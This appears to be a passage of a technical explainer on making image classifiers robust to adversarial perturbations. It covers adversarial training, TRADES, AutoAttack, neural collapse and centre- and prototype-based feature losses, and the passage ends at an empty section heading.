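# Aligning features within classes to make classifiers robust to perturbed inputs

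## Classifiers, perturbed inputs and adversarial training

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Neural networks do this very accurately on ordinary pictures, but a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make the same network return a wrong label. A picture altered this way is called an adversarial example. One family of defences trains the classifier so that pictures of the same class produce similar internal activations, in the hope that a small change to a picture will then move those activations too little to alter the label.

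### Encoder, head and loss

A classifier comes apart into two pieces. The encoder, usually everything before the last layer, turns an input x into a vector of activations f(x), the features. The classifier head, usually the last layer, turns the features into one score per class, and these scores are the logits. Hotegni and Peitz (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness through Multi-Objective Representation Learning*, draw the line in the same place. In the conventional design, which Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, take as their starting point, the head holds one weight vector w_k for each class k, and the logit is an inner product:

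z_k = w_k · f(x)

The label is the class with the largest logit, so two inputs with the same features get the same label, however different they look. A perturbation can change the label only by changing the features f(x), which is the reason for working on features.

To train the network one needs a number that says how wrong it is. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, p_k(x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the cross-entropy loss for an input whose true class is y is

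L(θ, x, y) = −log p_y(x)

where θ stands for all the weights of encoder and head together. The loss is near zero when the network puts almost all its probability on the right class, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks. Cross-entropy asks only that the right logit exceed the others. Two pictures of cats can lie far apart in feature space and both have a low loss, and this is the slack that a feature objective takes up.

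Most of the experiments use three sets of small pictures:

- CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes.
- CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size in 100 classes.
- Tiny-ImageNet has photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes.

Results on pictures this small may not carry over to full-sized photographs.

### Chosen and random perturbations

Croce and Hein (2020) give the usual formal definition of an adversarial example in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. If a classifier correctly labels an input x as y, an adversarial example is a valid image x′ that lies within a distance ε of x and gets a label other than y. The perturbation budget ε is most often an ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR images the standard budget is 8/255, with pixel values scaled from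 0 to 1. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. The attack must be stated because no practical attack is sure to find every adversarial example. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and the bound is looser when the attack is weak.

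Random noise does far less damage than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. Suppose a logit responds linearly, and with the same strength a, to each of an image's 3,072 pixel values. Noise that moves each value up or down by ε at random mostly cancels out, and typically shifts the logit by about εa√3072, or 55εa. An attacker who chooses every sign to push the logit the same way shifts it by 3,072εa, which is 55 times as much. Real networks are not linear, but the gap appears in experiments too. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, reimplemented an earlier method that trains on copies of each image with Gaussian noise added. The network kept 94.64% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a gradient attack with a budget of 0.031 (8/255, rounded) cut that to 0.15%.

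### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to train on the attacker's pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this down as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖∞ is its largest entry in absolute value, and E is the average over training pairs (x, y). The inner maximization represents an attacker who looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most for a fixed network. The outer minimization represents the trainer, who adjusts θ to make this worst-case loss low on average.

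Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇L(θ, x^t, y)) )

In this formula, x^t is the perturbed image after t steps, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then brings any value that exceeds the budget back within it. On CIFAR-10, the training attack took 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8 (all on the 0–255 scale). Seven steps in one direction would change a value by 14, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8.

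Generating training examples with one large step takes much less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that, at this budget, a network trained on them overfits to the narrow set of perturbations that one step produces and has no resistance to PGD. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that uses only gradients.

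Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. It kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, whereas the ordinarily trained network had almost no robustness.

Some of that loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues split the robust error into two parts: the ordinary error, and the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Their toy example is an interval on which the true label flips every ε. The perfect classifier makes no ordinary errors there, but an attacker can fool it on every point. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker. Real images need not behave this way, but the example rules out any general guarantee that a classifier can be made robust without losing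 accuracy.

Their method, TRADES, gives each part of the error its own term and lets the trainer set the balance:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max_{‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε} KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

The first term is cross-entropy on the clean image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_k p_k(x) log( p_k(x) / p_k(x′) ), which is zero when the network predicts the same probabilities for the clean and perturbed images and grows as the predictions diverge. The second term does not use the label y, so its attack searches for the perturbed image whose prediction differs most from the clean one, whichever class is correct. The weight β (1/λ in Zhang and colleagues' notation) controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.31% at β = 0.1 to 87.01% at β = 1 and 81.72% at β = 5, while robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 26.53% to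 44.68% and then 50.64%. The trade-off was less favourable at higher β, since going from 1 to 5 gained about six points of robust accuracy but lost about five points of clean accuracy.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, proposed a variant, MART, which computes the classification loss on the perturbed image instead of the clean one and adds a penalty on the most probable wrong class. It also multiplies the divergence by 1 − p_y(x), so that this term weighs most on images that the network gets wrong even without a perturbation:

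−log p_y(x′) − log( 1 − max_{k≠y} p_k(x′) ) + β · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) · ( 1 − p_y(x) )

### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

PGD needs a useful gradient to find adversarial examples. Without one, the attack fails and the defence looks strong, even though other search methods can still find adversarial examples. This failure is called gradient masking, and *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes it as one of the most common reasons why a defence appears to work and is later broken.

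Gradient masking can arise unintentionally. In the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, every term contains either the factor 1 − p_y or the probability of a wrong class. If the network is almost certain of the right answer, all these factors are close to zero, and finite-precision arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 produces that certainty without changing any predicted label. Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. Its gradient was zero for nearly every pixel value, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective. The model kept 79.67% accuracy under an attack on the plain cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under a broader set of attacks. This is a problem for feature objectives because logits are inner products with the features. A loss that happens to lengthen the feature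 vectors also inflates the logits, which can raise the accuracy measured under PGD without making any decision more robust.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were broken, randomised, or extremely small or large. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two that did not. They list several warning signs, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step attack, or an attacker without access to the gradients beating one who has it. An attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, since it can replace the whole picture, so if it fails, the attack is at fault. Established methods need these checks too. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that TRADES sometimes looks more robust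 than it is.

AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's answer, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the tester to tune.

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a rule that halves the step size when progress stalls.
- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search towards each of nine wrong classes in turn. Its loss is a ratio of differences between logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect on it.
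- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and does not aim for the highest loss within the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, judging only by the network's output scores.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any one of the four attacks succeeds. This measures the worst case for each image, which is the right measure because an attacker needs only one attack to work. An average over the four would credit a defence for blocking the attacks it happens to handle well. For example, a model by Xiao and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 79.28%. The four attacks, in the order above, left it at 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%, so FAB had no effect. Counted together, they left 18.50%, lower than the strongest attack alone, because different attacks broke different images.

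Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test, and a defence that withstands it could still fail against an attack designed for that defence. AutoAttack is still the common measure of robustness, and a far better one than PGD alone. In independent re-tests of 49 published models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case. The model of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, and a larger TRADES network scored 53.08%, down from 56.61% under 20-step PGD. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the AutoAttack results of 98 robust CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024. On average, they reached 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy at the 8/255 budget, and the most robust model reached 93.6% and 75.28%.

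### Three targets for the features

The losses described so far act on the head's output. A feature objective adds a term that acts directly on f(x), pulling it towards one of three kinds of target.

Training can pull an input's features f(x) toward a class prototype, a vector c_y that stands for the whole class. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues add the penalty (λ/2)‖f(x) − c_y‖² to the cross-entropy, where λ sets the penalty's weight, so the pull grows with the distance from the prototype. They also use c_y as the head's weight vector for that class, though other methods keep the two separate.

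The target can also be other members of the class, rather than a vector that represents the class. The loss then compares the examples in a training batch with one another and draws together those that share a label. In the contrastive form that Hotegni and Peitz use, it also pushes apart those with different labels.

Training can instead align the features of an input x with those of its perturbed copy x′. Hotegni and Peitz also use a term that does this, one minus the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. They compute it after an extra linear layer, which they discard after training. TRADES does something similar with predictions instead of features.

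Matching each image with its perturbed copy x′ doesn't require two images of cats to lie close together, so a class could be spread across feature space even if every image is next to its copy. Pulling images towards a prototype does gather the class, but if the trainer applies this pull only to clean images, the formula doesn't include x′, so any robustness would be a side effect.

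## Why compact classes should resist perturbation, and when they do not

If the features of each class sit in a small cluster and the clusters are far apart, a perturbation has to move an image's features a long way to reach the wrong cluster. *Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples by Encouraging Discriminative Features* (Agarwal, Nguyen and Schonfeld, 2018) hypothesizes that low variance within classes and high variance between them leave less room for adversarial perturbations. But robustness also depends on how far a perturbation can move the features, and that distance often matters more than the size of the clusters.

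### A condition for a safe label

Take a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class prototype. Three distances determine whether an attacker can change that label:

- r is the largest distance from a clean feature vector f(x) to its own prototype c_y.
- D is the smallest distance between any two prototypes.
- s is the largest distance that a perturbation within the budget can move the features.

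By the triangle inequality, the perturbed features f(x′) lie within r + s of their own prototype. Every other prototype is at least D from c_y, so it is at least D − (r + s) from f(x′). The right prototype is therefore the nearest whenever r + s < D − (r + s), which simplifies to

r + s < D/2

Suppose D = 10, r = 1 and s = 3. The perturbed features are at most 4 from their own prototype and at least 6 from any other, so the label can't change. Now let s = 20. The condition fails even at r = 0, when the class is a single point, because an attacker who can push the features towards another prototype needs to move them only slightly more than 5. Shrinking the class from r = 1 to r = 0 raises the displacement that the classifier can tolerate from 4 to 5, which is the maximum for D = 10.

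The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Features may move far in a direction that isn't toward any other prototype, and the label then stays the same even though r + s exceeds D/2.

Rescaling the features does not improve robustness. If the encoder multiplies every feature by 10 and the prototypes move out to match, D becomes 100, r becomes 10 and s becomes 30, so the inequality holds or fails exactly as before. Xu, Li and Yang (2021) in effect tested this on CIFAR-10 in *An Orthogonal Classifier for Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*. They fixed the prototypes at seven lengths, from 7 to 13, and trained an encoder for each on clean and perturbed images. Clean accuracy stayed between 80.1% and 80.6%. Accuracy under AutoAttack was between 43.5% and 44.2% for six of the lengths and 40.1% for the other, with no trend as length increased.

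The same condition covers many ordinary classifier heads. The squared distance from the features to a weight vector w_k is ‖f(x)‖² − 2w_k · f(x) + ‖w_k‖². The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last if all the weight vectors have the same length. The class with the largest logit is then the one with the nearest weight vector, assuming the head adds no separate constant to each logit.

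### How far a perturbation moves the features

The displacement s depends on how steeply the encoder responds to its input. The local Lipschitz constant K is the smallest number for which

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ K · ‖x′ − x‖∞

holds for every x′ within the budget. It follows that s is at most Kε, and that the label is safe if K < (D/2 − r)/ε. With D = 10, r = 1 and the usual budget of 8/255, K must be below 127.5.

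An encoder can't be arbitrarily flat, since it has to tell the classes apart. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) notes that if two training images of different classes are very close together, any classifier that fits both must be steep near them. In the example above, features of different classes are at least D − 2r = 8 apart, so if two training images of different classes differ by δ in pixel space, the encoder's steepness must reach at least 8/δ somewhere on the line between them.

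Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured δ and found that the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differs by 0.212, about seven times the usual perturbation budget. The data therefore require a steepness of only about 38, well under the limit of 127.5. The two requirements are compatible for any D and r as long as δ is greater than 2ε.

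In a related result, Yang and colleagues proved that if images of different classes are always at least 2ε apart, there is a classifier that labels every image correctly and keeps the label under any perturbation smaller than ε. Their construction gives each class a score proportional to the distance, in pixel space, from the input to the nearest image of that class, and picks the class with the lowest score. This score can't change faster than the input does. But the construction depends on having every image that each class could contain, so it proves that a robust and accurate classifier exists without showing how to train one.

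Trained networks differ greatly in steepness. Yang and colleagues estimated the steepness of networks' outputs, rather than their features, by searching around each test image for the perturbation with the largest ratio of output change to input change. On CIFAR-10, the average was 425.71 after ordinary training, 26.23 after adversarial training and 13.05 after TRADES with β = 6. Accuracy under 10-step PGD was 0%, 43.51% and 48.58%, respectively. On larger photographs from a subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 0.005, adversarial training cut the average from about 32,229 to 288 and raised accuracy under attack from 7.89% to 82.25%.

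Low steepness alone does not make a classifier robust. A method that penalises large gradients reduced steepness on CIFAR-10 to 28.53, almost as low as adversarial training did, but its accuracy under the same attack was only 21.32%. One possible reason, based on the inequality, is that the limit on K shrinks along with D/2 − r, so a smooth network whose classes are close together can still be easy to fool.

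### Compactness on clean images controls only r

A loss that pulls clean features towards their prototypes reduces r, but the loss can reach zero without making the encoder any less sensitive to changes in its input.

Agarwal and colleagues do not address this gap. They argue that features of the same class should have low variance because an image and a barely altered copy should get the same label. That requirement concerns s, but the variance is measured across different images. Two photographs of cats usually differ by far more than 8/255 in some pixel, so drawing their features together need not affect how the network responds to perturbations of either one within the budget. Their networks did withstand PGD better than ordinary ones, but were not tested against AutoAttack, which appeared two years later.

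Xu and colleagues report the starkest case of compact classes giving no protection. They fixed ten prototypes of length 10 at right angles to one another, about 14.1 apart, and trained a 32-layer encoder to minimise the squared distance from each clean image's features to its prototype. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 92.62% clean accuracy and 78.85% under 50-step PGD, but 0.00% under AutoAttack. Gradient masking had inflated the PGD score.

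They then added a second term, the same squared distance but for the worst perturbed copy PGD could find. The sum r + s bounds this distance, so the new term penalises displacement as well as spread. When this term had four fifths of the weight, accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 43.64%, close to the 46.39% under PGD, while clean accuracy fell to 81.21%.

### The margin proposition

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, give a formal argument for separating the classes. For each image, they define the adversarial polytope as the set of all features that a perturbation within the budget can produce. Let λ be the largest distance from the centre of this set to the edge of a convex shape drawn around it. Their proposition is that if a classifier keeps a margin m > 2λ between the two closest samples of different classes,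 its decision boundary is guaranteed to be robust within the budget.

If every feature vector lies within r of its prototype, the closest samples of different classes are at least D − 2r apart. Since λ corresponds to s here, substituting D − 2r for m and s for λ in m > 2λ gives r + s < D/2.

The proposition takes λ as given, but Mustafa and colleagues' training loss, which pulls features towards their own prototype and pushes them away from the others, contains no term that limits λ. Training could widen the margin and enlarge the polytopes at the same time, as simple rescaling does. The margin must also hold for the images the classifier receives in use, which a margin between training images doesn't ensure. Finally, some boundary can separate polytopes that don't overlap, but the trained head may use a different one.

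### Scatter before and after an attack

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues measured how the features of several 18-layer networks spread out, with and without an attack. One of their measures compares the scatter within each class to the distance between classes:

Σ_j [ Σ_{i in class j} ‖f(x_i) − μ_j‖² / ( N_j ‖μ_j − μ‖² ) ]

Here μ_j is the mean feature vector of class j, N_j is the number of images in the class, and μ is the mean over all images. A lower value means the classes are tighter relative to their separation, and rescaling the features does not change it. The attack on the features was 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

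| Dataset and training | Scatter, clean | Scatter, attacked | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.029 | 0.597 | 94.39% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.082 | 0.161 | 83.78% | 48.20% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.156 | 0.254 | 81.38% | 49.00% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 0.011 | 0.114 | 76.24% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 0.023 | 0.041 | 57.91% | 24.98% |
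| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 0.032 | 0.049 | 57.99% | 25.06% |

Ranking these networks by how compact their classes are on clean images gives the wrong order for robustness. The ordinary network has the tightest classes on both datasets and no robustness, while TRADES has the loosest classes and the highest accuracy under AutoAttack. Ranking them by class separation doesn't give the right order either. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues also measured the angle between each class's weight vector and the nearest weight vector of another class on CIFAR-10. It averaged 82 degrees in the ordinary network, 74 after adversarial training and 80 for TRADES.

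The growth in scatter under attack is more informative. On CIFAR-10, scatter grows about 21-fold for the ordinary network, twofold after adversarial training and 1.6-fold for TRADES. This growth is still an imperfect stand-in for s, because scatter measures spread around a class mean. If an attack moved every image of a class in the same direction, the scatter could stay small while every predicted label changed.

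### Neural collapse

Ordinary training, if it goes on long enough, produces very compact classes without any feature objective. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, followed three network architectures on seven image datasets well past the point where they classified every training image correctly. As the loss continued to fall, four things happened together, which they named neural collapse:

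- The features of each class converged to the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the mean of all features, approached equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. With C classes the cosine of each angle tends to −1/(C − 1), so ten classes end up about 96 degrees apart.
- The head's weight vectors lined up with the class means.
- The network's label became that of the nearest class mean.

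This arrangement, a regular simplex, is possible only if the number of classes is at most one more than the number of feature dimensions. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) addresses cases with more classes than that.

Neural collapse is a good test of the compactness argument. The network becomes a nearest-prototype classifier whose prototypes are the class means, with r close to zero and D as large as possible for features of a given length. If these properties were enough, training a network for longer would make it robust.

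Papyan and colleagues thought that collapse made networks more robust. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they took 100 test images and used an attack called DeepFool to look for the smallest perturbation that changed the predicted label. Between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch, this perturbation grew, relative to the size of the image, by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452. The mean is nearly ten times the median, so a few combinations must account for most of the average gain. The smallest perturbation can also grow while a network still has no robustness to perturbations of the size normally used in tests.

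Their theoretical argument has the same gap as the margin proposition. They model the features as a class mean plus Gaussian noise and prove that, for class means of limited length, the simplex makes errors rarest as the noise shrinks. The model adds this noise directly to the features and sets its size in advance, so it doesn't describe how far a change to the pixels would move the features.

#### Collapsed networks under attack

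Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested collapsed networks by training two architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs and then perturbing the training images. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 barely disturbed the collapse. Under a 10-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to 0%, features with the same true label no longer gathered around a common point, and the class means no longer formed a simplex.

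When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by predicted label, the mean feature vector of each group pointed in almost the same direction as the clean mean of that predicted class. The perturbation had moved the features from one cluster to another rather than scattering them at random, an effect they call "cluster leaping". This result wasn't guaranteed, because the attack was designed only to raise the loss on the true label, not to reach any particular wrong class. Targeted attacks, which pushed each class towards the next one in the list, succeeded every time. The features again landed close in angle to the target's mean, although the lengths of the feature vectors varied.

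Such a leap is a displacement of roughly D, and anything over D/2 in the right direction would be enough. No reduction in r can compensate for that, so the earlier example with s = 20 is plausible.

Adversarial training, by contrast, collapsed the features of both clean and perturbed training images onto the same simplex, with the perturbed ones spread somewhat more widely around each class mean. Assigning each image to its nearest class mean was then a robust classifier on the training data. Networks can also become robust without this collapse, as they did with TRADES. Both terms of its loss went to zero, yet its features stayed about ten times less collapsed than after adversarial training, and their means did not approach a simplex. The looser scatter that Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues found for TRADES is consistent with this result.

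Su and colleagues also found that in the early layers of the ordinary networks, the features of attacked images were as collapsed as those of clean images. A nearest-mean classifier built on those layers still labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly, so the displacement seems to build up as the signal passes through the network. The 40% is probably too high as a measure of robustness, because the attacker targeted the network's final output, not the early-layer classifier.

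#### Training images and new images

All of this collapse occurs on training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that the features of test images do not collapse, and that in several settings more collapse on the training set went with worse performance on the test set. Su and colleagues also found that test features do not collapse, and that this lack of collapse is even more pronounced after robust training. So r, s and the safety condition can be good on the training set and still fail on new images. The gap can be wide, as in Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which withstood PGD on about 93% of training images but only 44% of test images.

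Even on training images, full collapse is an idealisation. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that Papyan and colleagues measured a ratio of within-class to between-class variance of around 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for a subsample of ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within a normal number of training steps on two image datasets and two text datasets.

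Theory explains why collapse occurs better than it explains how an attack affects collapse. Much of it treats the training features as free variables and leaves out the encoder, so, as Su and colleagues remark, it cannot represent a perturbed input. Wu and Mondelli (2025) include the encoder in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* and prove that, for a three-layer network, the features of each class lie close to their mean whenever the training loss and its gradient are both small. This result bounds the spread of training features but not s.

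Some recent defences impose a particular layout on the features instead of letting one emerge. *3D-ANC* (2025) spaces the class centres at equal angles, as in neural collapse, to protect classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds. *CCAR* (2026) avoids this simplex layout because it spreads information across all the feature dimensions. It instead confines the features to separate blocks, leaving regions of near-zero activation that are meant to absorb a perturbation. Whether these regions are large enough to do so depends, again, on how steep the encoder is.

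## Pulling features towards a class centre

The simplest way to make a class compact is to give it a centre in feature space and penalise the distance between each image's features and that centre. The designer can update the centres as the features change during training, train them as parameters, or fix them before training begins.

### Centre loss

Wen and colleagues (2016) introduced centre loss for face recognition in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*. For a batch of training images x_i with classes y_i, the loss is

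L_C = ½ Σ_i ‖f(x_i) − c_{y_i}‖²

where c_j is the centre of class j. The gradient with respect to f(x_i) is f(x_i) − c_{y_i}, so training moves each image's features straight towards their centre.

Ideally each centre would be the mean of its class's features. But the encoder changes at every training step, and an exact mean would require running the whole training set through it each time. Centre loss makes do with the images in the current batch. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, in *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, the journal version of their 2019 paper, write the update as

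c_j ← c_j − α · Σ_{i: y_i = j} (c_j − f(x_i)) / (1 + n_j)

Here n_j is the number of images of class j in the batch and α is a learning rate. The update moves the centre a fraction α · n_j/(1 + n_j) of the way towards the mean of those images. With α = 0.5, four images move it 40% of the way and a single image moves it 25%, so one unusual image can't move the centre far. If the batch has no images of the class, the sum is zero and the centre doesn't move.

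Centre loss isn't enough on its own, because an encoder that returns zero for every image, with every centre at zero, has zero centre loss but can't distinguish between classes. Wen and colleagues therefore train on cross-entropy + λ · L_C, where the cross-entropy keeps the classes apart, the centre loss pulls the features within each class together, and λ sets the balance between the two.

In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) see this balance as the method's weakness, because training can never concentrate on compactness. In their CIFAR-10 tests, a 32-layer network kept 4.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255 with centre loss, against 3.6% with cross-entropy alone. Clean accuracy was about 93% in both cases. Mustafa and colleagues got a slightly larger gain by applying centre loss at three depths of a 110-layer network. Accuracy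 under 10-step PGD rose from zero to 6.93%, but clean accuracy fell from 90.80% to 86.29%. None of these networks had adversarial training. Centre loss in its original form therefore does very little, even against an attack that tends to make defences look stronger than they are.

### Prototype conformity loss

The 2019 paper by Mustafa and colleagues, which contains the margin proposition discussed above, keeps the pull towards the centre and adds two pushes. For an image with features f and class y, and K classes in all, the prototype conformity loss is

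‖f − c_y‖ − (1/(K − 1)) · Σ_{j≠y} ( ‖f − c_j‖ + ‖c_y − c_j‖ )

- The term ‖f − c_y‖ pulls the features towards their own centre.
- The terms −‖f − c_j‖ push the features away from the centres of the other classes.
- The terms −‖c_y − c_j‖ push the centres themselves apart.

The centres are trainable parameters, which gradient descent adjusts along with the network's weights. Training adds this loss to the cross-entropy.

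The push terms don't interfere with the pull term if the centres are held fixed. By the triangle inequality, ‖f − c_j‖ is at most ‖f − c_y‖ + ‖c_y − c_j‖. Moving f a distance t away from its own centre c_y therefore adds t to the pull term and lowers the loss by at most t through the push terms, so the loss is lowest when f is at c_y.

The journal version squares all three distances. This looks like a harmless change, but it alters what the loss does to the features. Mustafa and colleagues give the gradient with respect to f as

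2 · ( f − c_y − (1/(K − 1)) · Σ_{j≠y} (f − c_j) )

The sum has K − 1 terms, each containing one f, so the two f's cancel and leave 2(m − c_y), where m is the mean of the other classes' centres. The gradient doesn't depend on where the image's features are, so every cat gets the same push, whether its features lie short of the centre, on it or beyond it. When the squared loss acts directly on the features, it separates the classes but doesn't make each class more compact. Any compactness must come from elsewhere in training.

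Neither version of the loss has a lower limit. If all features equal their class centres, the unsquared loss is minus twice the average distance from c_y to the other centres, so doubling every feature and every centre makes the loss twice as negative. This rescaling adds no robustness, as the safety condition r + s < D/2 showed, and it can make the logits large enough to cause gradient masking. Other parts of training presumably limit how large the features and centres grow.

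#### Auxiliary branches

Mustafa and colleagues apply the loss at intermediate depths of the network as well as to the final 1,024-dimensional features, with a separate set of centres at each depth. At each intermediate depth, a small auxiliary branch turns the activations into a vector by averaging them over all positions in the image, and one of these branches then applies a linear layer. The ordinary softmax head still makes the prediction, so an attacker only has to make that head misclassify the image.

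Applying the loss at several depths is reasonable because Su and colleagues found that the displacement caused by an attack seems to build up from layer to layer. On CIFAR-10, Mustafa and colleagues trained the network for 200 epochs with cross-entropy and another 300 with the joint loss, then tried the loss at different depths. They attacked it using PGD with a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255.

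| Where the loss acts | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 90.80% | 0.01% |
| First layer only | 74.30% | 0.01% |
| Final features only | 91.11% | 13.56% |
| Final features and one branch | 90.63% | 20.70% |
| Final features and two branches | 90.45% | 27.23% |

Applying the loss at the first layer lowered clean accuracy by 16 points with no benefit, probably because activations that early cannot yet separate the classes. Each of the later positions seemed to add robustness, though this conclusion is reliable only if the attack used to test it was strong enough.

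### Centres fixed in advance

Pang and colleagues drop the cross-entropy altogether. They choose the centres before training, never move them, and minimise only

½‖f(x) − μ_y‖²

where μ_y is the fixed centre of class y. This is centre loss with the moving part removed. The encoder can't cheat by sending everything to zero, because the centres stay in different places whatever the encoder does. Pang and colleagues call it the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, after the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two clusters are relative to their spread. They model each class as a cluster with the same spread in every direction, so here it is the ordinary distance.

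All the centres have the same length, 10 in most of the experiments, and the layout makes the smallest angle between any two of them as large as possible. For K classes, the procedure is:

1. Put the first centre at distance 1 along the first axis.
2. Choose the coordinates of each later centre one at a time, so that its inner product with every earlier centre is −1/(K − 1).
3. Use one further coordinate to bring the centre's length to 1.
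4. When all the centres are in place, multiply them by 10.

The centres for two classes are the ends of a line segment, those for three are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and those for four are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Neural collapse produces the same simplex. With ten classes and centre vectors of length 10, any two centres are 10 · √(2 + 2/9), or about 14.9, apart.

#### The density argument

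Pang and colleagues base their case for compactness on the amount of training data rather than on geometry. They start from an earlier theoretical result that robust learning can need far more training examples than ordinary learning. Because new images are expensive, they propose packing the existing ones more densely in feature space, in the hope that each point will have enough neighbours for the classifier to learn a robust label.

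Pang and colleagues argue that cross-entropy doesn't produce such density because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. A low loss puts features on the correct side of a boundary but doesn't stop them from spreading out there. With fixed centres, an image whose loss is C lies at distance √(2C) from its centre, so images move closer to the centre as the loss falls. Pang and colleagues also count how many images share a region. Under the softmax, these are the images with the same true class and the same closest rival class. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images and 1,000 classes, which leaves fewer than two images per region on average. With fixed centres, the whole class shares a region, which is about 1,300 images.

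This is the density of clean images, so the argument has the same gap as the geometric one. The loss does not limit how far a perturbation moves the features, and with these centres, a displacement of about 7.5 towards another centre is enough to change the label.

Pang and colleagues do see a different limitation. Equal spacing treats all classes as unrelated, which may suit CIFAR-10 but not CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups of five. They suggest placing 20 widely spaced centres and then five closer ones around each. Another variant lets each centre μ_y drift from its assigned place μ*_y at a price:

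½‖f(x) − μ_y‖² + (1/2α) · ‖μ_y − μ*_y‖²

As α shrinks towards zero, this becomes the original loss. They left the testing of both variants to future work.

Ali, Migliorati and colleagues (*Beyond cross-entropy*, 2020) also put the classes on the corners of a simplex, but their Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss acts on the distribution of each class's features instead of each image's distance from a centre. The loss trains the network to produce a Gaussian cloud of features around each corner. They report adversarial robustness, with clean accuracy that matches or exceeds that of the best existing methods.

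### What the developers reported

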